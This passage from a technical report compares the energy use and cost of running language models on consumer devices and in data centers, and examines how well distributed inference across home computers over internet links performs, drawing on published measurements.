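| Laptop, 16 GB | 14% | 18 tokens/s | 140,000 | 14 million |
| Phone | 27% | 15 tokens/s | 270,000 | 27 million |

Folding@home attracted about one million devices at its peak, so a very popular project might reach that number with volunteers alone. One hundred million gaming PCs would be 40% of all those in existence, and no volunteer project has come close to that.

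At the larger scale, consumer devices could run millions of copies of a model, as Amodei says a frontier training cluster could. But the model would trail the frontier by perhaps 15 months, or much longer on phones, and each copy might stop running when the device's owner starts a game.

A data center could also produce the same output with few chips, because each chip can batch, or handle many conversations at once. The 160,000 copies on gaming PCs would write about 6.3 million tokens per second in total. It would take 1,800 H100s to match them, at GigaGPU's figure of 3,500 tokens per second per chip for a model of similar size. Matching the 16 million copies would take about 180,000 H100s, a tenth of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Gaming PCs could batch too. If their cards have enough memory left for the extra KV caches, handling four conversations at once might triple their output,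 as it did on an M5 Max laptop. The 100 million gaming PCs would then match about 540,000 H100s, around 1% of the AI computing sold so far.

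## What does a token cost on one device and in a data center?

A gaming PC that runs a 32-billion-parameter model for one person uses roughly 18 times as much energy per token as a data center that runs the same model for many people. Most of that gap comes from batching, and only a small part from better chips. But at typical household prices, the PC's electricity costs about as much per token as an online provider charges for the same model. Buying a gaming card just to chat with a model almost never saves money. Local inference is clearly cheaper when someone already owns the hardware and either runs many requests at once or uses a model that reads few weights per token.

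### Why batching saves energy

A chip that draws one watt for one second uses one joule (J). The energy behind each token is therefore:

energy per token = power ÷ (batch size × decode steps per second)

Each decode step generates one token per request, so a batch of 32 spreads the energy used to read the weights over 32 tokens. The chip draws more power when it does more arithmetic, but the increase is far less than proportional. Saad-Falcon and colleagues measured an Nvidia B200 drawing 255 watts with one query at a time and 883 watts with 64 at a time.

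The saving from batching runs out for two reasons. Each extra request adds arithmetic, and once the arithmetic takes longer than reading from memory, doubling the batch doubles the length of the step. Each request also adds a KV cache, which takes up memory and must be read at every step. In *TokenPowerBench* (2025), increasing the batch from 32 to 256 reduced the energy per token of a 70-billion-parameter model by only about 25%. Lengthening the prompts from 2,000 to 10,000 tokens roughly tripled the energy per token.

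### A worked example

Qwen3-32B takes 16 GB at exactly 4 bits per weight. Its KV cache grows by about 0.26 MB per token, so a 2,000-token conversation needs about 0.5 GB. The table assumes every conversation has this length and each chip draws its full rated power, 575 watts for the RTX 5090 and 700 watts for the H100. It also assumes both chips reach 70% of their advertised bandwidth, a little less than the best programs achieve on the RTX 5090.

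| Chip | Conversations at once | Read per step | Steps per second | Tokens per second | Energy per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | 1 | 16.5 GB | 76 | 76 | 7.6 J |
| H100 | 1 | 16.5 GB | 142 | 142 | 4.9 J |
| H100 | 32 | 32.8 GB | 72 | 2,290 | 0.31 J |
| RTX 5090 | 16 | 24.4 GB | 51 | 820 | 0.70 J |

In the third row, for example, the chip reads 16 GB of weights and 16.8 GB of KV caches at each step. At 70% of 3,350 GB per second, it can run about 72 steps per second, so each token takes 700 watts ÷ (32 × 72 tokens per second) = 0.31 joules. This figure and the others are rounded.

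With one conversation on each chip, the H100 uses about a third less energy per token than the gaming card. Batching cuts the H100's energy per token by a factor of 16. The gaming card can achieve a similar reduction if its owner has 16 tasks to run at once.

Arithmetic doesn't limit speed in any of these cases. The model needs about 64 billion operations per token, and an H100 can do 989 trillion per second, enough for about 15,000 tokens per second. With 2,000-token conversations, arithmetic never becomes the limit, because reading a conversation's KV cache takes longer than the arithmetic for its next token. If reading the caches took no time, arithmetic would become the limit at about 74 conversations at once.

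The data center's energy advantage falls from a factor of 25 to a factor of 6 when conversations reach 16,000 tokens. At that length, each conversation's KV cache takes up 4.2 GB, so an H100 with 80 GB of memory has room for about 14 conversations. Its energy per token rises to 1.6 joules, while the gaming card running a single conversation uses 9.3 joules. The advantage would shrink less for models with smaller caches.

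In *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, Yang and Armour (2026) had four reasoning models write very long answers. The energy per token rose by a factor of 2.0 to 4.9 between the first 8,000 tokens of output and the last. As the answers grew, the server had less room for other requests, and by the end it was running only 19 to 37% as many at once as at the start.

The data center also powers cooling, host computers and idle machines. According to Google's production figures, which Yang and Armour cite, total energy is about 1.7 times what the active AI chips use. This raises the H100's figure from 0.31 to 0.52 joules per token. The gaming PC's processor, fans and power supply might bring its draw at the wall to 700 watts, or 9.2 joules per token, which is about 18 times the data center's figure.

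### How the example compares with measurements

The example's energy figure for a data-center GPU with one user is too high. Yang and Armour ran a 70-billion-parameter model on eight H100s, one request at a time, and measured 33 joules per token. That model takes up 141 GB. At the same energy per gigabyte, the smaller model in the example would use 3.9 joules per token, compared with the calculated 4.9. The eight GPUs drew about 400 watts each, well below their 700-watt limit.

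The example also overstates the saving from batching. Across seven configurations, Yang and Armour found that running one request at a time took 6.6 times as much energy per token as running the server at full load, with a range of 2.9 to 18.5. Their tests used hard mathematics and programming problems with long answers, for which batching helps least. For ordinary chat, the factor is probably between 6.6 and 16.

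For gaming cards, the best check is *Energy Efficiency of Locally Deployed LLMs* (Zähl, Dalipaj and colleagues, 2026), which measured 18 small models on an RTX 4060 Ti. The most efficient, with 0.5 billion parameters, used 0.27 joules per token. Mistral 7B used up to 8.6 times as much, or about 2.4 joules. If energy use rose in proportion to size, a model with 32 billion parameters would use 11 joules per token, more than the 7.6 calculated for the newer card. A half-billion-parameter model on a gaming card uses about as much energy per token as a busy H100 uses for a model 64 times larger.

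*From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) estimates that Qwen3-32B would need 0.10 joules per output token if only arithmetic used energy. The example's figure of 0.31 joules is above this rough minimum, so it is plausible.

Batching also helps some kinds of work much more than others. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues, 2026) measured a model with 1 billion parameters writing 10-token answers on data-center GPUs. With 512 tokens of context, a single request used 6.3 times as much energy per token as a batch of 16, but with 4,000 tokens it used only 1.17 times as much. The likely reason is that with a long context, almost all the energy goes into reading the prompt (prefill), which already shares each weight among thousands of tokens. A data center should therefore have a large advantage in writing essays but a small one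 in sorting long documents into categories.

Yang and Armour compared the chips directly by serving the same models, with large batches of simultaneous requests, on a DGX Spark, the $4,000 desktop, and on a GH200, a data-center chip. The desktop was much slower but used only about 1.4 times as much energy, counting the whole chip package in each case.

### The Intelligence per Watt study

The most quoted comparison of local and data-center efficiency is the study by Saad-Falcon and colleagues. They tested more than 20 local models on 8 accelerators with just over 1 million queries. About half were real ChatGPT prompts and half were reasoning questions, plus 38,500 academic test questions. They count a model as local if it uses at most 20 billion parameters per token. This definition includes gpt-oss-120b, which fits on a 128 GB laptop but not on any gaming card.

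The study has three headline results:

- Local models could answer 88.7% of single-turn chat and reasoning queries.
- Accuracy per watt rose 5.3 times between 2023 and 2025.
- Data-center chips were 1.4 to 2.3 times more efficient than a local chip running the same model.

The 88.7% figure assumes that someone picks the best of the 20 or more models for each query, knowing in advance which will succeed. The best single model, gpt-oss-120b, scored 71%, and Qwen3-14B about 60%. Having so many attempts helps a great deal on multiple-choice questions. If 20 models guessed independently on a question with ten options, at least one would be right 88% of the time. Real models do better than guessing and tend to make the same mistakes, so the size of the effect is unclear. Researchers at the chip company Graphcore, reviewing the work of Saad-Falcon and colleagues, raise the related objection that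 the cloud side could choose from only a few models.

The standard for success also varies by task. For chat, an AI judge had to rate the local model's answer at least as good as one from Qwen3-235B, a larger open-weight model. The best local model passed 89% of the time on chat but only 65% on the reasoning questions.

Accuracy per watt improved 5.3-fold from Mixtral 8x7B on a 2018 workstation card to gpt-oss-120b on Apple's M4 Max. Accuracy rose from 23% to 71%, a factor of 3.1, while power fell from about 290 watts to 170 by the study's figures, a factor of 1.7.

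Accuracy per watt ignores time, so a slow chip can score well while using a lot of energy for each answer. Accuracy per joule counts time, which makes it the better measure for anyone paying for electricity. An iPhone 16 Pro running Qwen3-4B took 37 seconds per query, compared with 3.5 seconds for an M4 Max. The iPhone had seven times the accuracy per watt of the M4 Max, but only twice the accuracy per joule.

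The Graphcore review gives the B200's advantage over the M4 Max as 1.4 to 2.3 times in accuracy per watt, but this range mixes two measures. The B200 was 1.4 times better per watt and 1.6 to 2.3 times better per joule. In both cases, Saad-Falcon and colleagues left out batching to compare the chips alone.

The revised paper includes a separate test of batching. With 64 queries at once, the B200's accuracy per joule rose by a factor of 11 to 20. Dividing each model's accuracy by its accuracy per joule gives the energy per query, shown here in watt-hours (1 Wh is 3,600 joules):

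| Model | M4 Max, one query at a time | B200, one query at a time | B200, 64 queries at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.2 Wh | 1.8 Wh | 0.15 Wh |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4.7 Wh | 2.9 Wh | 0.15 Wh |

With batching, the data-center chip used about 30 times less energy than the M4 Max, which is close to the worked example's 25.

However, the M4 Max's reported power draw looks too high. The accuracy and accuracy-per-watt results for the Qwen models imply that the chip drew about 350 watts, yet a MacBook Pro with the same chip draws at most 140. The study used a desktop Mac, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference. At 140 watts, the M4 Max would beat the B200 on accuracy per watt with one query at a time, and the batched B200's lead on Qwen3-8B would shrink from 28 times to 11. The finding that data-center chips are more efficient with one query at a time is therefore uncertain,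 but they would still have a large advantage with batching after this correction.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues also tested 245 multi-step tasks that required tools. Eight H100s got 2.4 to 3.0 times as much accuracy per joule as an M4 Max running the same model. The researchers describe this comparison as a sanity check because it included so few tasks.

### The same model, or a smaller one?

All the comparisons so far run the same model on the device and in the data center. People who claim that local AI saves energy are usually making a different comparison, between a small local model and a large remote one.

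Saad-Falcon and colleagues simulated a day with 80.2 million queries. Four small models on M4 Max chips handled the queries they could answer, and Qwen3-235B handled the rest in a data center, in batches of 16. This used 80% less energy than sending every query to the large model if all queries were assigned to the right model, and 64% less if 80% were.

According to the paper, most of that saving comes from using smaller models. A data center could run the same small models in batches and save even more. The simulation therefore strongly supports sending easy questions to small models, but only weakly supports running those models at home. A batch of 16 is also modest, since some of the servers Yang and Armour tested could accept up to 1,024 requests at once if memory allowed.

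A small local model may save hardly any energy per token. Yang and Armour report that one version of Qwen3-235B used roughly 3 joules per token on a busy server with eight H100s. Mistral 7B used about 2.4 joules per token on the gaming card that Zähl and colleagues tested. Both figures cover only the GPUs. Qwen3-235B is a mixture of experts with 22 billion active parameters, so it needs about three times as much arithmetic per token as Mistral 7B, but batching offsets nearly all of that difference.

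Other comparisons are harder to interpret. *Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants* (2026) gives 5.9 to 10.3 Wh per query for large open-weight models on a 512 GB Mac Studio and 1.6 Wh for cloud models. It attributes the gap to batching, but the models differ and the cloud figure is an estimate from earlier literature. *This Is Taking Too Long* (2026) estimates energy from computing time for Mistral models run locally and through the company's online service. The online service was faster than every local GPU, but computing time is a poor guide to its energy use because each chip may be serving many customers at once.

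The choice of model can matter as much as where it runs. On the same workstation card, Yang and Armour found that Granite 4.2 30B with reasoning on used 27 times as much energy as Gemma 4 26B with it off, and scored slightly lower. Turning on reasoning multiplied energy use by 3.7 on average. Among models that scored at least 80% on AIME, energy per correct answer ranged from 1.5 Wh for gpt-oss-120b on one workstation card to 50 Wh for GLM-4.7 on eight H100s. Running an efficient model locally can therefore use less energy than sending the same question to an inefficient one in a data center.

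### Electricity and API prices

Developers usually pay by the token for remote models, which their programs call through an API. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report that the API marketplace OpenRouter listed Qwen3-32B at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.45 per million output tokens in August 2025.

At 9.2 joules per token, the gaming PC uses 2.6 kilowatt-hours (kWh) to write a million tokens. The table gives the cost at three electricity prices. The lowest is the average for Finnish households in September 2025, which *Enabling Cloud-Level Accuracy in Edge AI through IoT Data Preprocessing* (2026) reports. The middle one is close to what American households pay, and the highest represents countries where electricity is expensive, such as Germany. The laptop row is based on the speed that Qiu and colleagues measured for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and an assumed power draw of 140 watts, the laptop's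 maximum.

| Set-up | Energy per million output tokens | At $0.13/kWh | At $0.20/kWh | At $0.40/kWh | API price, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090, Qwen3-32B, one conversation | 2.6 kWh | $0.33 | $0.51 | $1.02 | $0.45 |
| RTX 5090, Qwen3-32B, 16 conversations | 0.24 kWh | $0.03 | $0.05 | $0.09 | $0.45 |
| M4 Max laptop, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, one conversation | 0.48 kWh | $0.06 | $0.10 | $0.19 | $0.14 (gpt-oss-20b, a similar design) |

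For a single conversation with Qwen3-32B, the electricity to run the model locally costs about as much as the API. The provider pays less than 2 cents for electricity per million tokens, at 0.52 joules per token and $0.12 per kWh, the average US commercial price. The other 43 cents of the API price go towards chips, buildings, staff and any profit. If the API price has fallen since August 2025, local inference compares worse than it does here.

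Reading is much cheaper than writing on a local machine. An RTX 5090 can process very roughly 3,700 prompt tokens per second with this model, so reading a million tokens uses one or two cents of electricity at $0.20 per kWh, compared with $0.10 through the API. If a coding agent reads 20 tokens for every token it writes, each million tokens written would cost $0.70 to $0.90 in electricity, including the reading, or about $2.45 through the API. Many providers discount text they have already processed, which would reduce the difference.

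### Hardware already owned

If someone already owns the machine, electricity is the only significant extra cost. If the PC would have been on anyway, that cost is even lower than in the table, because only the power it draws above idle counts.

Local inference costs about the same as the API for single conversations with a model like Qwen3-32B, and more where electricity is expensive. It is cheaper for a mixture-of-experts model on an efficient laptop, for tasks that involve much more reading than writing, and for many simultaneous requests. For example, summarising a thousand documents overnight in batches costs perhaps a tenth of the API price.

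The cost advantage of running locally is largest when a tiny model is good enough. *Enabling Cloud-Level Accuracy in Edge AI through IoT Data Preprocessing* ran phi4-mini, a model with about 4 billion parameters, on a laptop GPU to interpret sensor data. On the indoor data, phi4-mini was right 97.4% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 98.1%. A thousand requests to phi4-mini used about 5 Wh, or $0.0006 of electricity. The cheapest cloud model in the comparison, GPT-5.4 nano, cost $0.086, which is 134 times as much. This ratio compares the electricity for a small model with the full price of a larger one, so it is weak evidence of which uses energy more efficiently.

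### Hardware bought for the purpose

An RTX 5090 cost $2,000 at launch, not including the rest of the PC. Generating text on it for two hours a day, one conversation at a time, produces about 550,000 tokens daily. A year of those output tokens would cost about $90 through the API, so even with free electricity, the card would take more than 20 years to pay for itself.

Even if it runs around the clock, the card never pays for itself at $0.20 per kWh, because the electricity for each token costs more than the API price. At the Finnish electricity price, the card would pay for itself after about seven years of generating tokens nonstop.

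With 16 conversations running day and night, the same card generates about 71 million tokens a day. It saves about $29 a day compared with the API and pays for itself in about 70 days. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (Knoop and Holtmann, 2026) finds that consumer cards are a bargain for small businesses under this kind of constant load. Its tests covered models with 8 to 27 billion parameters and between 4 and 256 simultaneous requests. Electricity cost $0.001 to $0.04 per million tokens at $0.12 per kWh, and including the hardware brought the total to about $0.02 to $0.09.

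Knoop and Holtmann calculate that the hardware pays for itself in under four months at 30 million tokens a day, which they call moderate use. That is 347 tokens per second nonstop, more than four times the RTX 5090's speed in a single conversation with Qwen3-32B. A busy office might need that many tokens, but a household almost certainly wouldn't unless it ran many agents at once.

Buying hardware makes each token expensive mainly because the hardware sits idle. Yang and Armour compared four kinds of machine, buying enough of each to match the output of one high-end workstation card. At second-hand prices, the chips cost $24,000 to $34,000, while a year of continuous electricity cost $500 to $1,700. A data center spreads the purchase cost over many customers and keeps its chips busy for much more of the day than one person can.

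A million gaming PCs could run 160,000 copies of K2 Horizon 7B, which would draw about 32 megawatts, assuming 200 watts per PC. The 1,800 H100s that could match their output would draw about 2 megawatts, including overheads. But the electricity would cost each PC owner only about 4 cents an hour, and whoever was using the copies might pay nothing.

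## Can internet links replace data-center links in running one large model?

Internet links can connect enough home computers to run a very large model, but each conversation will be slow. A trillion-parameter model spread over 17 gaming PCs would generate about two tokens per second for one user, and nearly all the time would be spent waiting for messages between the PCs. Serving many users at once raises the total output but doesn't make any single answer faster. Machines cabled together in one room avoid most of the delay and have run trillion-parameter models at 25 to 30 tokens per second.

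### Three ways to split a model

Each layer of a model receives the current token's state, which is a list of several thousand numbers, and changes it before passing it to the next layer. In a model with a trillion parameters, the state typically has about 7,000 numbers at 2 bytes each, or 14 KB.

Pipeline parallelism gives each device a block of consecutive layers. Each device runs its input through its layers and sends the result to the next device. The devices exchange little data, but they work on each token one after another, so adding devices doesn't generate each token faster.

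Tensor parallelism gives each device a slice of every layer. The devices work on the same layer at the same time, and each reads only its share of the weights, so a single conversation runs faster. But each device computes only a partial result, and the devices have to add these together before continuing. Engineers call this exchange an all-reduce, and standard designs need two in every layer.

Expert parallelism suits mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain many separate blocks of weights called experts. Each device stores some of each layer's experts. A small part of the layer picks the experts for the current token, and the token's state then travels to the devices that hold them and back.

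The table compares the three for a trillion-parameter model on 17 devices, assuming 60 layers, eight experts per token in each layer and 30 milliseconds (ms) for a message to get from one device to another.

| Method | Each device holds | Message delays per token | Total waiting time | Data sent by each device per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | A block of layers | 17 | 0.5 seconds | 14 KB |
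| Tensor | A slice of every layer | at least 120 | at least 3.6 seconds | at least 1.7 MB |
| Expert | Some experts from every layer | about 120 | about 3.6 seconds | about 0.8 MB |

Tensor parallelism is too slow even on home Wi-Fi. In *Prima.cpp*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) tested dllama, a tensor-parallel program, on four household devices. An 8-billion-parameter model took 1,150 ms per token across all four, but only 15 ms on the best device alone. In separate tests, each all-reduce took about 150 ms. A 70-billion-parameter model needs 160 all-reduces per token, so they would take about 24 seconds per token.

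Systems that work over the internet therefore use pipelines. Tensor parallelism is still useful inside one machine. For example, two graphics cards in the same PC can use it to act as a single stage of the pipeline.

### The delay for one conversation

In a pipeline, the time to produce one token is:

time per token = total compute time + sum over hops of (latency + data sent ÷ bandwidth)

Latency is the time even a tiny message takes to arrive. Bandwidth here means the network link's capacity, which is far lower than a chip's memory bandwidth.

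Mistral Large 4, for example, has 1.05 trillion parameters, and Mistral AI says 52 billion of them are active. At 4 bits per weight, the model takes up 525 GB, so it needs at least 17 cards with 32 GB each. Real 4-bit files are somewhat larger, and the cards also need room for KV caches, so 20 or more would be realistic.

Together, the cards read 26 GB of active weights per token, which takes about 15 ms at the RTX 5090's full speed. The state makes 16 hops from the first card to the last, and the chosen token makes one more hop back to the first. At 30 ms each, the 17 hops take 510 ms. Sending 14 KB over a link of 100 megabits per second (Mbps) takes about 1 ms, or 18 ms for the whole trip.

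The total is 543 ms per token, or 1.8 tokens per second. A 1,000-token answer would take nine minutes, and a reasoning model that writes 20,000 tokens before it answers would need three hours. Unlimited bandwidth would raise the speed only to 1.9 tokens per second.

Better broadband does little to reduce latency. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a message takes at least 20 ms to cross the United States even on a direct route, and routers and home equipment add more. Using machines that are closer together helps, as does using fewer of them. The next table applies the formula to machines with different amounts of memory. The first speed column assumes fast cables with a latency of 0.05 ms and ignores the time to send the data. The other two assume 100 Mbps links.

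| Machine | Number needed | Time to read weights | Tokens/s, cabled | Tokens/s at 10 ms per hop | Tokens/s at 30 ms per hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090, 32 GB | 17 | 15 ms | 65 | 4.9 | 1.8 |
| DGX Spark, 128 GB | 5 | 95 ms | 10 | 6.7 | 4.0 |
| MacBook Pro, M5 Max, 128 GB | 5 | 42 ms | 24 | 10 | 5.1 |
| Mac Studio, M3 Ultra, 512 GB | 2 | 32 ms | 31 | 19 | 11 |

These are upper limits, because they assume full memory speed and no software overhead. The gaming cards are the fastest option with fast cables but the slowest over the internet, because their small memories mean the model must be split across many cards, which adds network hops. This is a problem for volunteer systems, since gaming cards are far more common than Mac Studios with 512 GB.

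*Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (Cunningham, 2026) tests the simplest case, two machines, by splitting Mistral 7B between a gaming card at home and a rented cloud GPU. The home machine ran the first two and last two layers, so the text itself never left it, and the cloud GPU ran the 28 in between. Each token required sending about 8 KB each way over a connection with a round trip of 80 to 85 ms. That latency alone would limit the speed to about 12 tokens per second, and Cunningham measured 7.8 to 10.9. With a later decoding method, a 12-billion-parameter model ran at almost the same speed as Mistral 7B, as one would expect if the network takes up most of the time.

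Machines that are physically close can still have high latency between them. Cunningham rented GPUs in Texas from two companies, one of which sent all its traffic through servers in Virginia. The detour raised the round-trip time to between 200 and 400 ms and cut the speed to 1.2 tokens per second.

### BloomBee and the cost of distance

BloomBee is a system for running a model split across computers connected by the internet. Its developers, Chen, Duan and colleagues, first measured how much time the network takes (*Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization*, 2026). They used the Petals software to run LLaMA-30B, an older model with about 30 billion parameters, on three RTX 5090s. They tested it with the cards in one data center, connected at 45,000 Mbps, and with the cards in Maryland, North Carolina and Pennsylvania, connected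 at 331 and 76.5 Mbps.

Each stage sent 416 KB in both tests, but transfer time rose from 10 ms to 58 ms, or from 17.8% to 56.6% of inference time. These figures imply that total inference time rose 1.8-fold, from about 57 ms to 102 ms. Moving data between the GPU, the processor and the network card added only 3 ms, so the network itself is the part to improve.

The 416 KB covers 32 conversations served together. It takes about 45 ms to send at 76.5 Mbps, while the 13 KB from a single conversation would take 1.4 ms. Much of the measured delay therefore came from sending a large batch over a low-bandwidth link. For one conversation spread over a longer chain of more distant machines, bandwidth would be ample but latency would be high.

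BloomBee combines several remedies:

- **Fewer hops.** It can move KV caches from the graphics card to the computer's main memory, so that each card has room for more layers. In one test this cut the number of cards from three to two. On 20 Mbps links, total output rose by 21.6% even with one card fewer.
- **Planning.** A program decides how many layers each machine gets, based on its measured speed and connection, and leaves out machines that would slow the chain down. For 80 layers and eight machines, this takes less than a millisecond.
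- **Micro-batches.** BloomBee splits the 32 conversations into two groups of 16. While the first group's states are travelling, the card works on the second.
- **Compression.** Each number in a state takes up two bytes, and the first byte follows more regular patterns than the second. Separating them before compression reduced the data per hop from 416 KB to 313 KB with no loss of accuracy.

The gains were larger on slower links. Micro-batches raised throughput (total tokens generated per second) by 5% at 250 Mbps, 18% at 125 Mbps and 40% at 20 Mbps. Compression alone added 18% at 20 Mbps. Micro-batches and compression together gave BloomBee its best result, 1.76 times the throughput of Petals. On faster links neither helped much, and BloomBee switched them off.

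Chen and colleagues produced the 20 Mbps condition by limiting bandwidth inside a data center, so it probably doesn't include long-distance latency. They also ran a test with cards in California, New Jersey and Canada, connected by links of roughly 300 to 600 Mbps. BloomBee generated 108 tokens per second, 21% more than Petals, which generated 89. This second test is probably a better guide to what people with good connections would see.

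### Why more output doesn't mean faster answers

BloomBee's best result at 20 Mbps was 67 tokens per second in total across 32 conversations, so each user would have received about two tokens per second. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and intend the system for work that nobody is waiting for, such as processing large collections of documents overnight.

Micro-batches let each stage compute and send at the same time, so a stage takes only as long as the slower of the two rather than their sum. This overlap requires separate pieces of work, which a single conversation can't provide in ordinary decoding because the model has to finish one token before starting the next.

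In the trillion-parameter example, each card works for less than 1 ms out of every 543 ms and is idle otherwise. Keeping all 17 cards busy would take roughly 600 simultaneous conversations, each still running at 1.8 tokens per second or less. The weights leave only 19 GB of memory free across all the cards, or about 32 MB per conversation. SmolLM3, a small model, needs 74 KB per token for its KV cache. Even at that rate, 32 MB would hold only about 430 tokens. Filling the pipeline would therefore take more cards, which would add more hops.

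With so many conversations, bandwidth matters again. Each second, a 100 Mbps link can carry about 870 states of 14 KB each, and a 20 Mbps link about 170, so the slowest upload connection in the chain limits the output of the whole system. Chen and colleagues give a range of 20 to 500 Mbps for home connections.

### Guessing ahead over a slow network

The main way to speed up a single conversation is speculative decoding, usually with a small draft model that guesses the next few tokens. In a pipeline, this saves network trips as well as weight reads, and the network trips take much longer.

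Song, Chen and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Speculative Decoding in Decentralized LLM Inference* how much speculative decoding reduces the time spent waiting for links between machines. In a chain of N machines, ordinary decoding incurs the delay of N − 1 links for every token. If the large model accepts k tokens per pass, that delay occurs only once every k tokens, so the waiting time per token falls by a factor of k. They expect the method to help most with three to eight machines and a link latency of 3 to 10 times the computing time.

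The fastest settings with little or no loss of accuracy were about 2.6 times as fast as ordinary decoding on programming and mathematics problems, but an existing speculative method was already 2.3 times as fast on both. Part of the remaining gain came from checking less important tokens more loosely, so the output is no longer exactly what the large model would have produced. The test machines also had 100,000 Mbps links, and the results for longer chains are simulations. The formula is sound, but the tests provide little evidence about home connections.

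Cunningham tried a related method, lookahead decoding, over a real connection. Instead of using a draft model, it collects likely phrases from the large model's own intermediate guesses. It produced only 1.2 to 1.3 tokens per step on average, and Mistral 7B reached about 9 tokens per second. A good draft model would probably do better, since Song and colleagues got almost four accepted tokens per pass in some tests.

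Guessing ahead can also make things slower, because every guess has its own state, which has to cross every link. Some systems send a whole tree of alternatives to improve the chance that one branch is right. Suppose that each pass through the 17 gaming PCs carries 16 guesses and the large model accepts three of them. Ignoring the drafting time, the effect on 100 Mbps links would be:

| Conversations at once | Tokens/s each, ordinary decoding | Tokens/s each, with guessing | Bandwidth needed to break even |
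|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 3.7 | 24 Mbps |
| 32 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 770 Mbps |

Speculative decoding doubles the speed for one conversation. With 32 conversations, the extra data takes so long to send that each answer arrives at a third of the speed. The break-even figures come from Chen and colleagues' formula, in which the required bandwidth rises in proportion to the number of conversations. Batching and speculative decoding therefore work against each other on slow links, although operators of a shared system would want both.

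BloomBee reduces the problem by discarding unlikely guesses after the first machine, before they cross the internet. This removed 60% of the tree of guesses and kept 96% of the acceptance rate. But with 32 conversations, speculative decoding raised throughput by 12.5% on data-center links and 1% at 500 Mbps, and lowered it by 21% at 250 Mbps. These tests may understate how well speculative decoding works over real internet links, because guessing saves the most time when latency is high and the researchers seem to have restricted only bandwidth.

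A newer approach fills the pipeline with guessed tokens from one conversation. In *Speculative Pipeline Decoding*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a small module to predict a new token at every step, so a model split into n stages can work on n tokens of the same text at once. They report a larger speed-up than a leading speculative method when the number of stages is moderate. A chain of 17 home computers would be a hard case for this approach, since a wrong guess means discarding all the work behind it in the pipeline.

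### Machines in one home

Connections between devices in the same home or office fall between data-center and internet links in speed. Li and colleagues built prima.cpp for ordinary household devices on Wi-Fi, with bandwidth of 320 to 610 Mbps and latency of 3 to 7 ms. Their main test used an old Mac, a laptop and a desktop with gaming cards from 2018 to 2020, and a phone. Together these had 37 GB of free memory, too little for a 4-bit model with 70 billion parameters.

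Prima.cpp gets around this by giving each device several short blocks of layers instead of one long one, so each token goes round the ring of devices more than once. Each device loads its next block from its drive while the others are working. The 70-billion-parameter model took 674 ms per token, or 1.5 tokens per second, and 442 ms with speculative decoding. On the desktop alone, it took ten seconds per token. If each token went round the ring twice, the eight hops would account for only about 40 ms, so slow drives and old chips added much more delay than the Wi-Fi.

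Prima.cpp measures whether each extra device would help, and for smaller models of 8 and 14 billion parameters it used only the desktop. At 30 billion parameters, the model was too large for one card, so spreading its layers across devices cut the time per token from 202 ms to 72 ms. In another test, a 32-billion-parameter model reached 26 tokens per second with speculative decoding.

Expensive machines with direct cables do much better. Geerling (2025), in *1.5 TB of VRAM on Mac Studio*, tested four Mac Studios lent by Apple, together worth just under $40,000 and holding 1.5 terabytes of memory. He used exo, an open-source program for joining computers into one AI system, with a new feature, remote direct memory access (RDMA), that lets one computer read another's memory without going through the usual networking software. RDMA cut latency from 0.3 ms to under 0.05 ms.

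The four Macs ran Qwen3-235B at 32 tokens per second and Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with a trillion parameters, at about 30. AppleInsider reports that the best speed for Qwen3-235B on a single Mac in the same tests was 20.4 tokens per second, so four Macs were about 1.6 times as fast as one. Exo's developers advertise a speed-up of up to 3.2 times on four devices. Any speed-up requires tensor parallelism, however. When Geerling used llama.cpp, which passes the model's layers from machine to machine, Qwen3-235B got slower as he added Macs.

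*Running a 1T parameter model on a $40K Mac Studio Cluster* (Weinbach, 2025) shows how sensitive this arrangement is to delay. On a similar set of borrowed Macs, it reports 25 tokens per second for Kimi K2 with RDMA and 5 with ordinary networking over the same cables, a difference of 160 ms per token. Kimi K2 has 61 layers, so if both figures are for tensor parallelism, little more than 1 ms of extra delay per all-reduce would explain the whole slowdown, and an internet link adds many times that delay.

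These clusters are also hard to expand. No switch existed for the cables, so Geerling had to connect each Mac directly to every other and could join at most four. The prerelease software he tested sometimes crashed. Weinbach concludes that buying tokens from a provider is cheaper, and that such a cluster makes most sense for an office whose staff already have the machines on their desks.

Home users can also split the work by phase instead of by layer. Willison describes an exo set-up in which a DGX Spark processes the prompt and a Mac Studio generates the answer. The Spark does about four times as much arithmetic per second, and the Mac reads its memory three times as fast, so each handles the phase it is better at. The Spark sends the KV cache to the Mac over a 10,000 Mbps cable, starting with the early layers while it is still computing the later ones.

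### What data centers need between sites

AI companies are working on dividing the work this way between distant data centers. Each site keeps a complete copy of the model, and one site sends the other a KV cache once per request. This avoids a network delay on every token, but the transfers are large.

*Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), by researchers at Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University, measures how fast prefill produces this data. One eight-GPU server running MiniMax-M2.5, which has 229 billion parameters, generates about 60 gigabits per second (Gbps) of KV cache when it reads prompts of 32,000 tokens. A cluster of 512 GPUs would need a link of 3,800 Gbps, more than ordinary connections between sites can carry. Newer models that keep a full cache in only some of their layers need much less. For Ring-2.5-1T, which has a trillion parameters, the same cluster would need about 170 Gbps.

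The researchers then modelled a service with 32 GPUs for reading at one site and 64 for writing at another, joined by a 100 Gbps link. Sending only the longer prompts to the reading site used an average of 13 Gbps. Throughput was 54% higher than with 96 of the cheaper writing GPUs at a single site, but only about 15% higher for the same money. The researchers calculated these results from measured timings, and the model is internal to Moonshot AI.

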